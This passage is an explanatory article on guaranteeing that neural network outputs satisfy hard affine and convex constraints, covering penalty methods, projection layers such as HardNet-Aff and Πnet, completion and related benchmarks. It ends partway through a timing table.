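# Guaranteeing that a neural network's outputs satisfy hard constraints, and why most methods handle only affine or convex ones

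## What a hard output constraint is, and why a penalty in the loss does not enforce one

A hard output constraint is a condition that a neural network's output must meet on every input, whatever the network has learned. For example, a controller must never command more torque than a motor can deliver, and in a model of a water network, the predicted flow out of a pipe junction must equal the flow in. Ordinary training does not guarantee such conditions, because it only brings the output close to the right answer on typical data, and an output can be very close to the right answer and still violate a constraint.

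Hard constraints matter in fields where an output that breaks a rule even slightly may be useless. Grid operators repeatedly solve the optimal power flow problem, which sets the generators' output within the physical limits of the grid. *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the safety-critical problems that a network could solve in place of a conventional solver. Robots have to avoid collisions. Physical simulations should conserve mass and energy, as *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) notes. Synthetic tabular data may also have to satisfy constraints, and *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) describes a method that adjusts each generated row entry by entry until it satisfies a set of linear inequalities.

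### Networks and constraint sets

A network is a function f(x) that turns an input x, such as a set of sensor readings, into an output y, a list of one or more numbers. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training uses a loss, which measures how bad the outputs are on a collection of examples, and gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. In *POLICE*, Balestriero and LeCun (2022) attribute the success of deep networks to how easily this procedure fits almost any target function. Theory partly supports this, since large enough networks have the universal approximation property, meaning that they can come arbitrarily close to every function in some broad class, such as the continuous functions on a bounded region. But as Min and Azizan observe, a network can approximate a function that satisfies a constraint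 and still violate the constraint itself, especially where the function only just satisfies it. For example, if the correct output is 1 and the largest allowed output is also 1, an output of 1.001 violates the constraint.

The constraint set C(x) is the set of outputs allowed for input x. An output is feasible if it lies in C(x) and infeasible otherwise. The set may be the same for every input, as with a motor's torque limit, or it may depend on the input, as with the free space around a vehicle. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) treats this as a basic distinction between methods, since some work only when the set is fixed.

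An equality constraint fixes a quantity. For the pipe junction, with two flows in and one out, the constraint is y₁ + y₂ − y₃ = 0. An inequality constraint bounds a quantity, such as a valve opening that must stay between 0 and 100 per cent. Both examples are affine, meaning they have the form Ay = b or Ay ≤ b, where the matrix A and the vector b may depend on the input. Ordering constraints are affine too. In *SLP-ProbHard*, Bekele and D'Oria (2026) predict seven flow levels of a river, from the flow it exceeds 95 per cent of the time to the flow it exceeds 5 per cent of the time. The first level must be at least zero, and each later level must be at least as high as the one before it. A bounded region defined by affine inequalities is called a polytope, and its corner points are called vertices.

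A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Every affine constraint gives a convex set, but convex sets can also have curved edges. For example, a drone with a cap r on its total horizontal thrust must satisfy y₁² + y₂² ≤ r², which is a disc. Replacing ≤ with = or ≥ makes the set nonconvex. With =, only the rim of the disc remains. A network that outputs a compass heading as a cosine and a sine has this constraint with r = 1. The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both lie on the unit circle, but their midpoint does not. With ≥, the allowed set is everything on or outside the circle. *lapanda* (2026), which describes a solver for constrained layers, represents a round obstacle in a vehicle's path this way.

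### A vehicle and an obstacle

The obstacle problem is nonconvex even when the output is a single number. Suppose a vehicle approaches a blockage and its steering network outputs y, the sideways offset in metres at which it will pass, with negative values on the left. The vehicle gets through only if |y| ≥ 1. The allowed set has two pieces, y ≤ −1 and y ≥ 1, and it is nonconvex because −1 and 1 are both feasible but their midpoint, 0, causes a collision. *ShardNet* (2026) deals with the same structure in more dimensions, where a controller's output must lie in a union of polyhedra (regions defined by affine inequalities) that changes with the input.

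Ordinary training can fail here even on faultless data. Suppose half the recorded drivers pass at 1.5 and half at −1.5. The mean squared error of the answer y is ½(y − 1.5)² + ½(y + 1.5)² = y² + 2.25, which is smallest at y = 0. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) cites this left-or-right case as a reason to abandon the squared-error loss for driving. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) reports a similar result for a robot, using 100 demonstrations of pushing a block past an obstacle, split equally between left and right. A controller trained by plain regression on the recorded actions learned to push the block straight ahead. This failure cannot happen when the feasible set is convex, because any average of feasible outputs is then also feasible.

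### What a penalty does

The usual remedy is a soft constraint. The designer adds a penalty term to the training loss and trains as before. The term grows with the violation and is scaled by a coefficient λ. This method is popular because it works with almost any constraint whose violation one can compute, but it does not guarantee that the network's outputs satisfy the constraint.

Take the limit y ≤ 1 and let the data favour y = 2. With a squared penalty the loss is

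(y − 2)² + λ · max(0, y − 1)²

Above the limit its derivative is 2(y − 2) + 2λ(y − 1), which is zero at

y = (2 + λ)/(1 + λ) = 1 + 1/(1 + λ)

The output is 1.5 for λ = 1, 1.1 for λ = 9 and 1.001 for λ = 999, and it stays above the limit for every finite λ. This is because the squared penalty is flat at y = 1 while the task term has slope −2, so a small step over the limit always lowers the total loss. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (Dolgopolik, 2018) gives the general argument. A smooth penalty has zero derivative at any feasible point, so the penalized loss can have its minimum at the constrained solution only if the task loss is already flat there. Raising λ also makes training harder, because the loss has curvature 2(1 + λ) above the limit, and plain gradient descent on y diverges there unless its step size stays below 1/(1 + λ).

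Without the square, things look much better. The loss

(y − 2)² + λ · max(0, y − 1)

has derivative 2(y − 2) + λ above the limit. Its minimum is at y = 2 − λ/2 as long as λ < 2, and at exactly y = 1 once λ ≥ 2, because the penalty now has a kink at the limit that is steep enough to cancel the slope of the task term. The threshold of 2 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable task loss would fall if someone relaxed the limit slightly. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook *Numerical Optimization*, gives the general theorem. Under standard conditions the unsquared penalty has a local minimum at the constrained solution whenever λ exceeds the largest multiplier, and *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) uses the same threshold. Below it a problem may have no solution at all. Minimising −5y subject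 to y ≤ 1 is trivial, but with λ = 3 the penalised loss falls forever as y grows. Grontas and colleagues include this loss of solutions among their reasons for avoiding soft constraints.

Even an unsquared penalty with a large λ can still leave violations on new inputs, because the network uses the same weights for every input and the loss contains terms only for the training inputs. Suppose a network with a single weight, f(x) = wx, is trained on one example, x = 1 with target 2, under the limit y ≤ 1 and with λ = 2. Training finds w = 1, so the output at x = 1 is exactly 1. At x = 1.5, which was not in the training loss, the output is 1.5, which breaks the limit.

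More data narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Balestriero and LeCun note that the number of samples needed to cover a region grows exponentially with its dimension. Ten points per axis make 100 points in two dimensions and ten billion in ten. The calculation above also requires training to reach the exact minimum, which it rarely does in practice. According to *DiffSlack* (2026), how well penalties work depends on the penalty weights, the quality of the optimisation and the coverage of the training data. None of these guarantees that the constraints hold, and Min and Azizan measured penalised networks violating them on test inputs.

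Choosing the coefficient is also a nuisance. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) criticise a cruder practice common in deep learning, which is to add the constraint function itself to the loss, with a fixed coefficient c, instead of its violation. In their counterexample, the task is to minimise cos y for y between 0 and π/2, subject to an upper limit on sin y. With the limit at 0.5, the answer is y = π/6. No coefficient gives this answer, because the loss cos y + c · sin y has its minimum at π/2 for every c below 1, which violates the limit, and at 0 for every c above 1, which satisfies the limit but makes cos y larger than necessary.

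They exempt penalties on the violation from this criticism, and an unsquared one does reach π/6 if λ is large enough. The textbook theorem requires λ to exceed the multiplier, which is about 0.58 here, but it guarantees only a local minimum. In a nonconvex problem the global minimum may be elsewhere, and for any λ below about 1.73 the lowest loss on the interval is at the infeasible point π/2.

Ramirez and colleagues prefer to adjust the coefficient during training, raising it while the model violates the constraint and lowering it when there is slack. They tested this Lagrangian approach on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. None of 20 fixed coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, gave an average of 70 per cent. The 14 smallest left it between about 50 and 54 per cent, and the six largest raised it to 75 or more. The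 adaptive version reached 70 per cent for 15 of 20 step sizes. This is good evidence that the approach works for requirements on a model's average behaviour, but it does not help much with a limit that every output must respect. They also concede that a constraint satisfied on the training data need not hold on new data. When an output constraint has a structure that can be exploited, they advise building the constraint into the output layer.

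### Projection and the enforcement layer

In that design, the ordinary network, now called the backbone, produces a raw output, and a final enforcement layer maps it to a feasible one. Some familiar components already work this way. A sigmoid maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and a softmax turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1.

For less convenient sets, a common choice is projection, which replaces the raw output with the nearest point in C(x), the z that minimizes ‖z − y_raw‖. Under the limit y ≤ 1, the projection is min(y_raw, 1). Attached to the one-weight network, it returns 1 at x = 1.5, and its output would still satisfy the limit at x = 1000 with any other value of w. Under the constraint |y| ≥ 1, projection sends 0.1 to 1 and −0.1 to −1, but it has no single answer at 0, which is equally close to 1 and −1. This ambiguity does not arise when the set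 is convex.

Training gradients pass through the enforcement layer, so the backbone learns with the correction in place. Goertzen and colleagues stress this because a correction added only after training can move a well-trained network's output to a feasible but much worse one. Grontas and colleagues note that the constraint now specifies what the output must do and the loss specifies what it should preferably do, with no coefficient needed to balance the two.

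### What a guarantee can mean

A per-input guarantee comes from correcting the network's output each time it processes an input. This requires some extra computation on every call, and it works wherever the designer can state C(x) and C(x) contains at least one point, which *ShardNet*, for example, has to assume for every input. A region guarantee is a property of the weights, so the condition holds for every input in a stated region without any correction at run time. Balestriero and LeCun obtain one by shifting the network's bias terms until the network is exactly affine on a chosen polytope of inputs. Their method adds no computation after training, but the guarantee doesn't extend outside the polytope.

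Guarantees also differ in how exactly the output satisfies the constraint. A closed formula such as min(y_raw, 1) satisfies it exactly, up to rounding error. Many projections have no such formula and need an iterative algorithm, which may reach the feasible set only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Min and Azizan label the two cases "always" and "asymptotic" in their comparison of methods. The method of Grontas and colleagues combines both, since after finitely many iterations its output satisfies the equality constraints exactly and the remaining constraints only approximately.

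Goertzen and colleagues prove, under regularity assumptions on the constraints, that their procedure shrinks the violation by at least a constant factor per step. If each step halves it, a violation of 1 falls below 0.001 after ten steps and below one millionth after twenty, but it may never reach zero. Users of such methods therefore set a tolerance, the largest violation they still count as satisfying the constraint. For an inequality, they can often compensate by tightening the constraint. If a vehicle must keep |y| ≥ 1 and the tolerance is 0.001, they can require |y| ≥ 1.001, which gives up a millimetre of road. An equality, such as the balance at the pipe junction, leaves no room for a margin, so the rest of the system has to handle an error as large as the tolerance.

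## Enforcing affine constraints on each output

Affine constraints are the easiest to enforce exactly, because the correction often has a closed formula.

### Equalities

Suppose the output y has to satisfy Ay = b, where each row of A holds the coefficients of one equation. Its projection z minimises ½‖z − y‖² subject to Az = b. At the minimum, z − y must be a combination of the rows of A, because otherwise a small move within the feasible set would bring z closer to y. So z = y − Aᵀλ for some vector λ with one entry per equation. Substituting this into Az = b gives AAᵀλ = Ay − b, and therefore

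z = y − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Ay − b)

At the pipe junction, A = [1, 1, −1], b = 0 and AAᵀ = 3. A raw output of (4, 3, 6.4) has 0.6 more flowing in than out. The formula subtracts 0.2 from each inflow and adds 0.2 to the outflow, which gives (3.8, 2.8, 6.6).

*Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (Chen, Constante Flores and Li, 2024) builds this formula into a network called KKT-hPINN, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) optimality conditions used in the derivation. A is fixed and b depends on the input, so the correction amounts to two extra layers with constant weights. If A also depends on the input, the layer has to invert AAᵀ on every call.

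One of their tests is a simulated reactor that turns benzene and ethylene into ethylbenzene. The network predicts the three outlet flows from the temperature and the two inlet flows. The benzene consumed must equal both the ethylene consumed and the ethylbenzene produced, which gives two equations. A third equation, between ethylene and ethylbenzene, follows from these two, and they had to leave it out because AAᵀ has no inverse when one row of A is a linear combination of the others. On scaled data, the plain network violated the equations by about 0.1 and a penalised one by about 0.0001. With the projection, the violation was about 0.0000001, which is rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic.

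The projection also made the network more accurate. In a model of a whole chemical plant with a single mass balance, the average test error over ten runs was 26 per cent lower than the plain network's. Projecting only after training lowered it by 2 per cent. Outputs that do not appear in the balance improved too. The penalised network's error was four times the plain network's, although Chen and colleagues note that this depends heavily on the penalty coefficient. *PL-KKT-hPINN* (2026) uses piecewise-linear projections to extend the method to nonlinear equations.

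### Predicting some outputs and solving for the rest

Alternatively, the network can predict only some outputs and the equations can determine the rest, which is called completion. At the pipe junction, it could predict the two inflows and set y₃ = y₁ + y₂. In *DC3*, Donti, Rolnick and Kolter (2021) use completion for equalities and then reduce any inequality violations with gradient steps. They argue that predicting fewer outputs is considerably more efficient than predicting and adjusting all of them. Completion also works for nonlinear equations that a numerical method can solve.

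The difficulty is choosing which outputs to predict. Min and Azizan give an example with two outputs and one equation, [x, x − 1]·f(x) = 1, or written out,

x·f₁ + (x − 1)·f₂ = 1

At x = 0 the constraint becomes −f₂ = 1, which fixes f₂ at −1 and leaves f₁ free. At x = 1 it becomes f₁ = 1, which leaves f₂ free. A network that predicts f₁ and solves for f₂ = (1 − x·f₁)/(x − 1) therefore divides by zero at x = 1, and one that predicts f₂ and solves for f₁ divides by zero at x = 0.

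Inputs near the bad point also cause problems for completion. At x = 0.99, predicting f₁ = 1 gives f₂ = −1, but predicting f₁ = 1.1 gives f₂ = 8.9, so completion magnifies a small error 99 times. The projection avoids this problem here because its AAᵀ is x² + (x − 1)², which is never below ½.

Completion also treats the outputs unequally, since only the solved-for output is adjusted to meet the constraint. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* reports that this often gave unstable values and gradients when the outputs were weights with a required total and a cap on each weight.

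### One inequality

Equality constraints alone are rarely enough. At the junction, the projection turns a raw output of (0.1, 5, 4.5) into (−0.1, 4.8, 4.7). The flows now balance, but the negative first value means that water runs backwards through the first pipe.

For a single inequality a·y ≤ b, there are two cases. If y satisfies it, nothing needs to change. If not, the nearest feasible point lies on the boundary a·z = b, and the equality formula applies. Both cases fit in one line:

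z = y − (a/‖a‖²) · max(0, a·y − b)

Min and Azizan's example has a = [−1; 1] and b = 0, so the second output must not exceed the first. The raw output [3; 5] violates this by 2, and ‖a‖² is also 2, so the formula subtracts [−1; 1] and returns [4; 4].

Applying this formula to several inequalities in turn does not generally work in one pass, because repairing one can break another. Suppose the example also has the limit y₁ ≤ 1 and the starting point is (1, 3). Repairing y₂ ≤ y₁ gives (2, 2), which breaks y₁ ≤ 1. Repairing y₁ ≤ 1 then gives (1, 2), which breaks y₂ ≤ y₁ again. Further repairs give (1.5, 1.5), (1, 1.5) and (1.25, 1.25). The sequence approaches the feasible point (1, 1) but never reaches it.

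### Several inequalities at once

Min and Azizan's HardNet-Aff avoids the repetition by correcting all the constraints together. It takes constraints of the form b_l ≤ Ay ≤ b_u, where A and both bounds may depend on the input. A one-sided constraint has an infinite bound on the other side, and an equality has two equal bounds. The enforcement layer computes

z = y + A⁺[max(0, b_l − Ay) − max(0, Ay − b_u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

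For each row of A, the bracket contains the change needed to bring that row's value to its nearest bound, or zero if the row's constraint is already satisfied. Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, multiplying the formula by A shows that each row's value changes by this amount. Violated constraints therefore end up on their bounds while satisfied ones keep their values, so correcting one constraint never violates another. The layer moves (1, 3) to (1, 1) in one step.

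HardNet-Aff can return a feasible point that is farther from the raw output than the nearest one. Suppose the constraints are y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, and the raw output is (0.5, 2). The output satisfies the first constraint, but its sum is 2.5, which exceeds the second constraint's limit by 1.5. HardNet-Aff keeps y₁ at 0.5 and lowers the sum to 1, so it returns (0.5, 0.5), which is 1.5 away from the raw output. The nearest feasible point is (−0.25, 1.25), about 1.06 away. Min and Azizan call their correction a parallel projection because the output moves parallel to the boundary of every constraint it already satisfies, in this case the line y₁ = 1. A constraint can therefore change the result even when the raw output satisfies it. Without y₁ ≤ 1, the layer would have returned (−0.25, 1.25).

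The formula requires A(x) to have full row rank for every input, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. A(x) can therefore have at most as many rows as there are outputs, although each row can have both a lower and an upper bound, which allows up to twice as many inequalities. *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (2026), which applies HardNet-Aff to flow conservation and capacity limits in transport networks, makes the same assumption. The assumption is restrictive if the outputs are the flows on individual links, because a capacity limit on every link already uses as many rows as there are outputs, and any conservation equation is a combination of those rows.

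HardNet-Aff allows nearly dependent rows, but they can cause large corrections. With y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + 0.01y₂ ≤ 1, the raw output (1, 1) breaks the second constraint by only 0.01, and the nearby point (0.99, 1) is feasible. But HardNet-Aff keeps y₁ at 1, so it has to move y₂ from 1 to 0.

### Why the layer does not limit what the network can learn

A layer that always returned the same feasible point would satisfy the constraints but be useless. Min and Azizan prove that HardNet-Aff keeps the universal approximation property if the inputs come from a closed and bounded region, A(x) is continuous and has full row rank there, and the backbones can approximate every continuous function. The corrected networks can then approximate every continuous function that satisfies the constraints.

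The idea of the proof is that a backbone close to a feasible target cannot violate the constraints by much. Let g be the target and f the backbone's output at some input. Since g satisfies every constraint, f can break them by no more than the difference between Af and Ag, which is at most ‖A‖·‖f − g‖. The layer multiplies the violations by A⁺, so it moves the output by at most ‖A⁺‖·‖A‖·‖f − g‖ for the lower bounds and as much again for the upper ones. Writing P(f) for the corrected output, this gives

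‖g − P(f)‖ ≤ (1 + 2‖A⁺‖·‖A‖) · ‖g − f‖

The factor in brackets has a finite maximum over the input region, so an accurate enough backbone makes the corrected error as small as desired. The factor is about 6.2 for the constraints y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, and about 400 for the nearly dependent pair. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

### HardNet's first two experiments

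In the first experiment, Min and Azizan trained networks to learn a function of one variable, x, on the interval from −2 to 2. The function has four pieces, each with one upper or lower limit that depends on x, so a single input-dependent affine inequality covers all of them. They used 50 training points, all between −1.2 and 1.2, and compared a plain network, one trained with a penalty for violations, DC3 and HardNet-Aff. Over the whole interval, HardNet-Aff had a mean squared error of 0.16 and no violations. The error was 1.85 for the plain network, 2.36 for the penalised one and 1.15 for DC3, and their largest violations ranged from 2.31 to 3.70.

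Most of that accuracy gain probably comes from information in the limits. For x above 1, the true function is 5(1 − x) + 3 and the upper limit is 4.5(1 − x) + 3, which is never more than 0.5 above it. When Min and Azizan repeated the experiment with training data from the whole interval, the gain disappeared. HardNet-Aff's error was 0.06, against 0.04 or 0.05 for the others. But the others still broke the limits, by up to 0.48 for DC3 and 0.73 for the plain network. A third version, with upper and lower limits and only ten training points, gave a similar result. The guarantee therefore holds for any amount of data, but the layer improves accuracy only where the constraints add information that the training data lack.

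The second experiment trained networks to replace an optimisation solver. Given x, the network has to find the y that solves

minimise ½yᵀQy + pᵀ sin(y) subject to Ay ≤ b and Cy = x

with 100 variables, 50 inequalities and 50 equalities, which is exactly as many rows as the rank condition allows. The training set consisted of 10,000 random values of x without solutions, and the loss was the objective itself. IPOPT, a standard solver for nonlinear problems, provided the reference. The violations below are the largest for each test problem, averaged over the test set.

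| Method | Objective (lower is better) | Inequality violation | Equality violation | Test time (ms) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | −14.28 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1182 | – |
| Plain network | −27.43 | 12.1 | 15.1 | 0.32 | 78 |
| Penalty | −13.13 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 78 |
| DC3 | −12.57 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.61 | 3607 |
| HardNet-Aff | −14.10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.69 | 1344 |

The plain network's objective looks far better than IPOPT's only because the network ignores the constraints. The penalised network violated all 50 equalities. Of the two networks with feasible outputs, HardNet-Aff came within about 1 per cent of IPOPT's objective and DC3 within 12 per cent. HardNet-Aff was more than 170 times as fast as IPOPT, but took 17 times as long to train as the plain network.

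### A nonconvex objective is not a nonconvex constraint

Donti and colleagues, who introduced this benchmark, describe it as nonconvex, as do Min and Azizan. The problem is nonconvex, but only because of the sine term in its objective. The constraints are affine, so the set of allowed outputs is convex, and the enforcement layer performs the same computation as it would without the sine term.

A nonconvex objective can leave the network with a poor solution, but it cannot make that solution infeasible. For example, minimising −y² subject to −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 is a nonconvex problem, but clipping y to the interval makes any output feasible. Minimising y² subject to |y| ≥ 1 has a convex objective, but its feasible set is split in two, as in the example of the vehicle and its obstacle. Good results on this benchmark are therefore no evidence that a method can handle nonconvex constraints. Donti and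 colleagues note that their correction procedure provably converges on this benchmark because its constraints are linear. They also test DC3 on AC optimal power flow, a realistic model of the grid with nonconvex constraints.

### More constraints than outputs

Even some simple convex sets violate HardNet-Aff's rank condition. One example is the triangle defined by y₁ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 0 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1. Its sides have three different directions, which gives three rows for two outputs, and the third row is the sum of the first two. A rectangle in the plane satisfies the condition because its four sides make only two rows with two-sided bounds.

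Even with a substitute for the missing inverse, HardNet-Aff can fail on a triangle, because it sets each row's target value independently and the targets can contradict each other. For the raw output (2, −0.5), the layer would have to leave y₁ at 2, raise y₂ to 0 and lower their sum to 1, which is impossible. Replacing the inverse with a least-squares solution gives (1.67, −0.33), which still violates two of the three constraints. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* encountered this problem with its capped weights, where the limits on each weight and the condition on their total give one row too many. It used a least-squares version of HardNet-Aff and added an exact projection at evaluation.

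Earlier methods could handle a triangle if it was the same for every input. Frerix, Nießner and Cremers (*Homogeneous Linear Inequality Constraints for Neural Network Activations*, 2019) enforce constraints of the form Ay ≤ 0, whose feasible set is a cone. They compute the cone's edge rays once, before training, and the network outputs non-negative weights for a sum of these rays. In their test on images of 784 pixels, 1,552 rays were enough and computing them took less than a second, but in the worst case the time grows exponentially. For general constraints Ay ≤ b, the network must also output vertex weights that add up to 1, and they found that training became slow.

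*LinSATNet* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the Sinkhorn algorithm, which repeatedly rescales a table of positive numbers until its rows and columns have the required totals. Its layer handles linear constraints with non-negative coefficients, but it only approaches feasibility step by step. The entry-by-entry method for tabular data mentioned earlier comes from *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024). In the triangle, it would first clip y₁ to between 0 and 1 and then y₂ to between 0 and 1 − y₁, which turns (2, −0.5) into (1, 0). Some generators broke the constraints in more than 95 per cent of their samples, but those using this method never did. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025), a later version also handles either-or rules. Min and Azizan point out that the entry-by-entry method is too slow when the constraints change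 with the input, because it must recompute its reduced constraints each time.

**Trying subsets of the constraints.** *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) drops the rank condition and allows any number of input-dependent affine constraints. If the raw output is feasible, CAffNet keeps it. Otherwise, it takes each subset of constraints no larger than the number of outputs, treats those constraints as equalities, and projects the raw output onto the points that satisfy them. It then discards the infeasible candidates and returns the one nearest to the raw output.

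For the triangle and the raw output (2, −0.5), there are six candidates. Projecting onto the three sides, extended to full lines, gives (0, −0.5), (2, 0) and (1.75, −0.75), all infeasible. The three pairs of sides give the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), of which (1, 0) is the nearest. Every non-empty set of this kind contains a smallest face, such as a corner. Treating some subset of the constraints as equalities describes exactly that face, so at least one candidate is always feasible.

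CAffNet has a second trainable output, w, which slides a candidate along the face it lies on. With w = 0, the method returns the nearest feasible point. With a nonzero w, training can find a better point on the same face. But sliding can make the output jump. Zhao and colleagues mention jumps when two candidates are equally near, and their formula also produces them at the edge of the feasible set. For example, under the constraint y₂ ≤ 0 with w = (0.5, 0), a raw output of (0, −0.001) is unchanged, while (0, 0.001) moves to (0.5, 0).

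The main drawback is the number of subsets, which reaches 616,665 with 20 constraints and 10 outputs. A reduced version, CAffNet-Lite, uses only single constraints and subsets of the largest size, which still leaves 184,776. In a small version of the learned-solver experiment, with five outputs, five inequalities and three equalities, CAffNet satisfied every constraint and came within 2 per cent of IPOPT's average objective. It took 1.3 seconds for 1,000 problems, compared with 26 seconds for IPOPT and about 0.002 seconds for HardNet-Aff. CAffNet-Lite did equally well in 0.7 seconds. HardNet-Aff, with eight constraint rows for five outputs, violated nearly all the equalities.

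Zhao and colleagues also report that CAffNet's mean squared error on a piecewise function was 73 per cent lower than a penalised network's. This is weak evidence, since the penalised network's error varied by more than that difference across the five runs. HardNet-Aff violated the limits in that test as well, but only because each piece had two upper and two lower limits on a single output. A user could merge these into the lower of the two upper limits and the higher of the two lower limits, which would satisfy the rank condition again.

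**Blending with a safe output.** Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, avoid subsets altogether. They compute two outputs, one from an ordinary network and one from a "safe" function that is feasible for every input in a known range. The layer first projects the network's output onto the equalities and then moves it towards the safe output just far enough to satisfy the inequalities:

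z = (1 − α)·y_task + α·y_safe

Let sᵢ be the slack of constraint i, the room left before its limit, which is negative when the output violates the constraint. The smallest α that satisfies every constraint is the maximum, over the violated constraints, of −sᵢ(task) / (sᵢ(safe) − sᵢ(task)). In the triangle, the safe output (⅓, ⅓) has slack ⅓ in all three constraints, and the raw output (2, −0.5) has slack −0.5 in two of them. Both violated constraints give α = 0.5/(⅓ + 0.5) = 0.6, and the blend is again (1, 0).

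The safe output needs positive slack. If it lay exactly on a constraint's boundary, the slightest violation of that constraint by the network's output would give α = 1 and discard the network's output entirely. Constante Flores and colleagues therefore choose the safe function to maximise its smallest slack over all inputs. They restrict it to affine functions of the input, known in robust optimisation as linear decision rules. If A is fixed and the input range is a polytope, this becomes a linear program that they solve once, before the network is used. For example, if y must lie between 0 and x, and x is between 1 and 3, then y = x/2 is optimal, with a slack of at least 0.5. If A depends on the input, they solve a semidefinite program instead, which is harder but still convex.

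A suitable affine rule does not always exist, even when every input has a feasible output. Suppose the outputs must satisfy y₁ ≥ |x₁|, y₂ ≥ |x₂| and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 for all inputs with |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1. Setting y₁ = |x₁| and y₂ = |x₂| works, but this rule is not affine. An affine rule must have y₁ ≥ 1 at the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and therefore also at their midpoint (0, 0). The same argument with (0, 1) and (0, −1) gives y₂ ≥ 1 at (0, 0), so the sum there is at least 2, which exceeds the limit of 1. Even when a suitable rule exists, the guarantee covers only inputs in the chosen range.

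Constante Flores and colleagues tested the method on a bond portfolio problem and on DC optimal power flow, a linear approximation of the grid problem, for grids with 14 to 200 nodes. The method violated no constraints in any test. On average, its solutions were at most 1.3 per cent worse than the optimum on the grids and 2.4 per cent worse on the portfolio, while the safe rule alone was 9 to 49 per cent worse. DC3 violated inequalities in all six tests and took over 300 milliseconds per problem, while the new method took less than 3.

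Gurobi, a conventional commercial solver, found the exact optimum in 0.2 to 5.5 milliseconds. It was faster than the network on the four smallest problems and took only about twice as long on the two largest. Someone who only needs the solution to an affine problem of this size has little reason to train a network.

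## Enforcing convex constraints on each output

HardNet-Aff's formula does not work for sets with curved edges, such as the disc y₁² + y₂² ≤ r² that limits a drone's thrust. A disc alone is easy to handle, because the nearest feasible point lies on the line from the raw output to the centre. But if the same two outputs have further limits, the nearest point usually has no convenient formula. A closed convex set always has exactly one point nearest to the raw output, so a layer can search for it numerically. Alternatively, the layer can move the raw output towards a known interior point until it becomes feasible, though the resulting point may not be the nearest one.

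### Solving the projection inside the network

The first design goes back to OptNet, in which Amos and Kolter (2017) used a quadratic program as a network layer. Agrawal and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to a much wider class of convex problems with the software library cvxpylayers. Min and Azizan's HardNet-Cvx, the convex counterpart of HardNet-Aff, projects outputs with layers of this kind. These layers rely on general-purpose solvers, which are slow when training calls them millions of times. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a solver built only to compute projections.

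Suppose the constraints are Ey = q and l ≤ Cy ≤ u. Πnet introduces auxiliary variables v = Cy to split the constraints into an affine part (Ey = q and Cy − v = 0) and a box (l ≤ v ≤ u). Projecting onto the affine part uses one matrix formula, as in the previous section, and projecting onto the box only requires clipping v. For a curved constraint, a disc or a cone with its own projection formula replaces the box.

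The solver then alternates between the two parts with the Douglas–Rachford algorithm. It keeps a working point s, which has a y-part and a v-part, and repeats four steps:

1. Project s onto the affine part and call the result z.
2. Reflect s through z, which gives 2z − s.
3. Clip the v-part of the reflected point to the box, and replace its y-part, p, with (p + 2σ·y_raw)/(1 + 2σ). Call the result t.
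4. Replace s with s + ω(t − z).

The numbers σ and ω affect only the speed of convergence. Averaging with y_raw in the third step makes the result the nearest feasible point rather than an arbitrary one.

For example, take the constraint y ≤ 1 and a raw output of 2, so that v = y, and let σ = ½, ω = 1 and s = (2, 2). The first projection z and the reflected point are both (2, 2). Clipping gives t = (2, 1), and s becomes (2, 1). The next projections are (1.5, 1.5), (1.25, 1.25) and (1.125, 1.125). Each pass halves the violation, so the output approaches 1 but never reaches it.

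The layer returns the y-part of z. Since z always lies in the affine part, the algorithm's running time affects only how closely the output satisfies the inequalities. If all the constraints are affine, the number of passes grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy. For general convex sets the usual guarantee is much weaker, and a tenfold smaller tolerance may require ten times as many passes.

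Training also needs the derivative of the output with respect to y_raw. Differentiating through every pass would use a lot of memory. Grontas and colleagues avoid this with the implicit function theorem. Once the algorithm has converged, another pass Φ leaves s unchanged, so s = Φ(s, y_raw). Differentiating both sides gives a linear system,

(I − ∂Φ/∂s) · ds/dy_raw = ∂Φ/∂y_raw

which they solve approximately with a second iterative method. In the example, the fixed point is s = (y_raw, 2 − y_raw). Its projection is (1, 1) for every y_raw above 1, so the derivative of the output is zero.

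### How fast and accurate Πnet is

Grontas and colleagues used the learned-solver benchmark from the previous section, with its sine objective and affine constraints. They tested the usual size of 100 variables and a larger one of 1,000 variables with 500 equalities and 500 inequalities. They accepted a solution if its largest violation was at most 0.001 and its objective was within 5 per cent of IPOPT's. Πnet met both thresholds comfortably, while DC3's violations on the large problems were too big for practical use. The table gives median solution times. For the JAXopt entry, they replaced their own layer with JAXopt, a general quadratic-program solver.

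| Method | 100 variables, one problem | 100 variables, 1,024 problems | 1,000 variables, one problem | 1,000 variables, 1,024 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | 33 ms | 42 s | 10 s | 3 hours |
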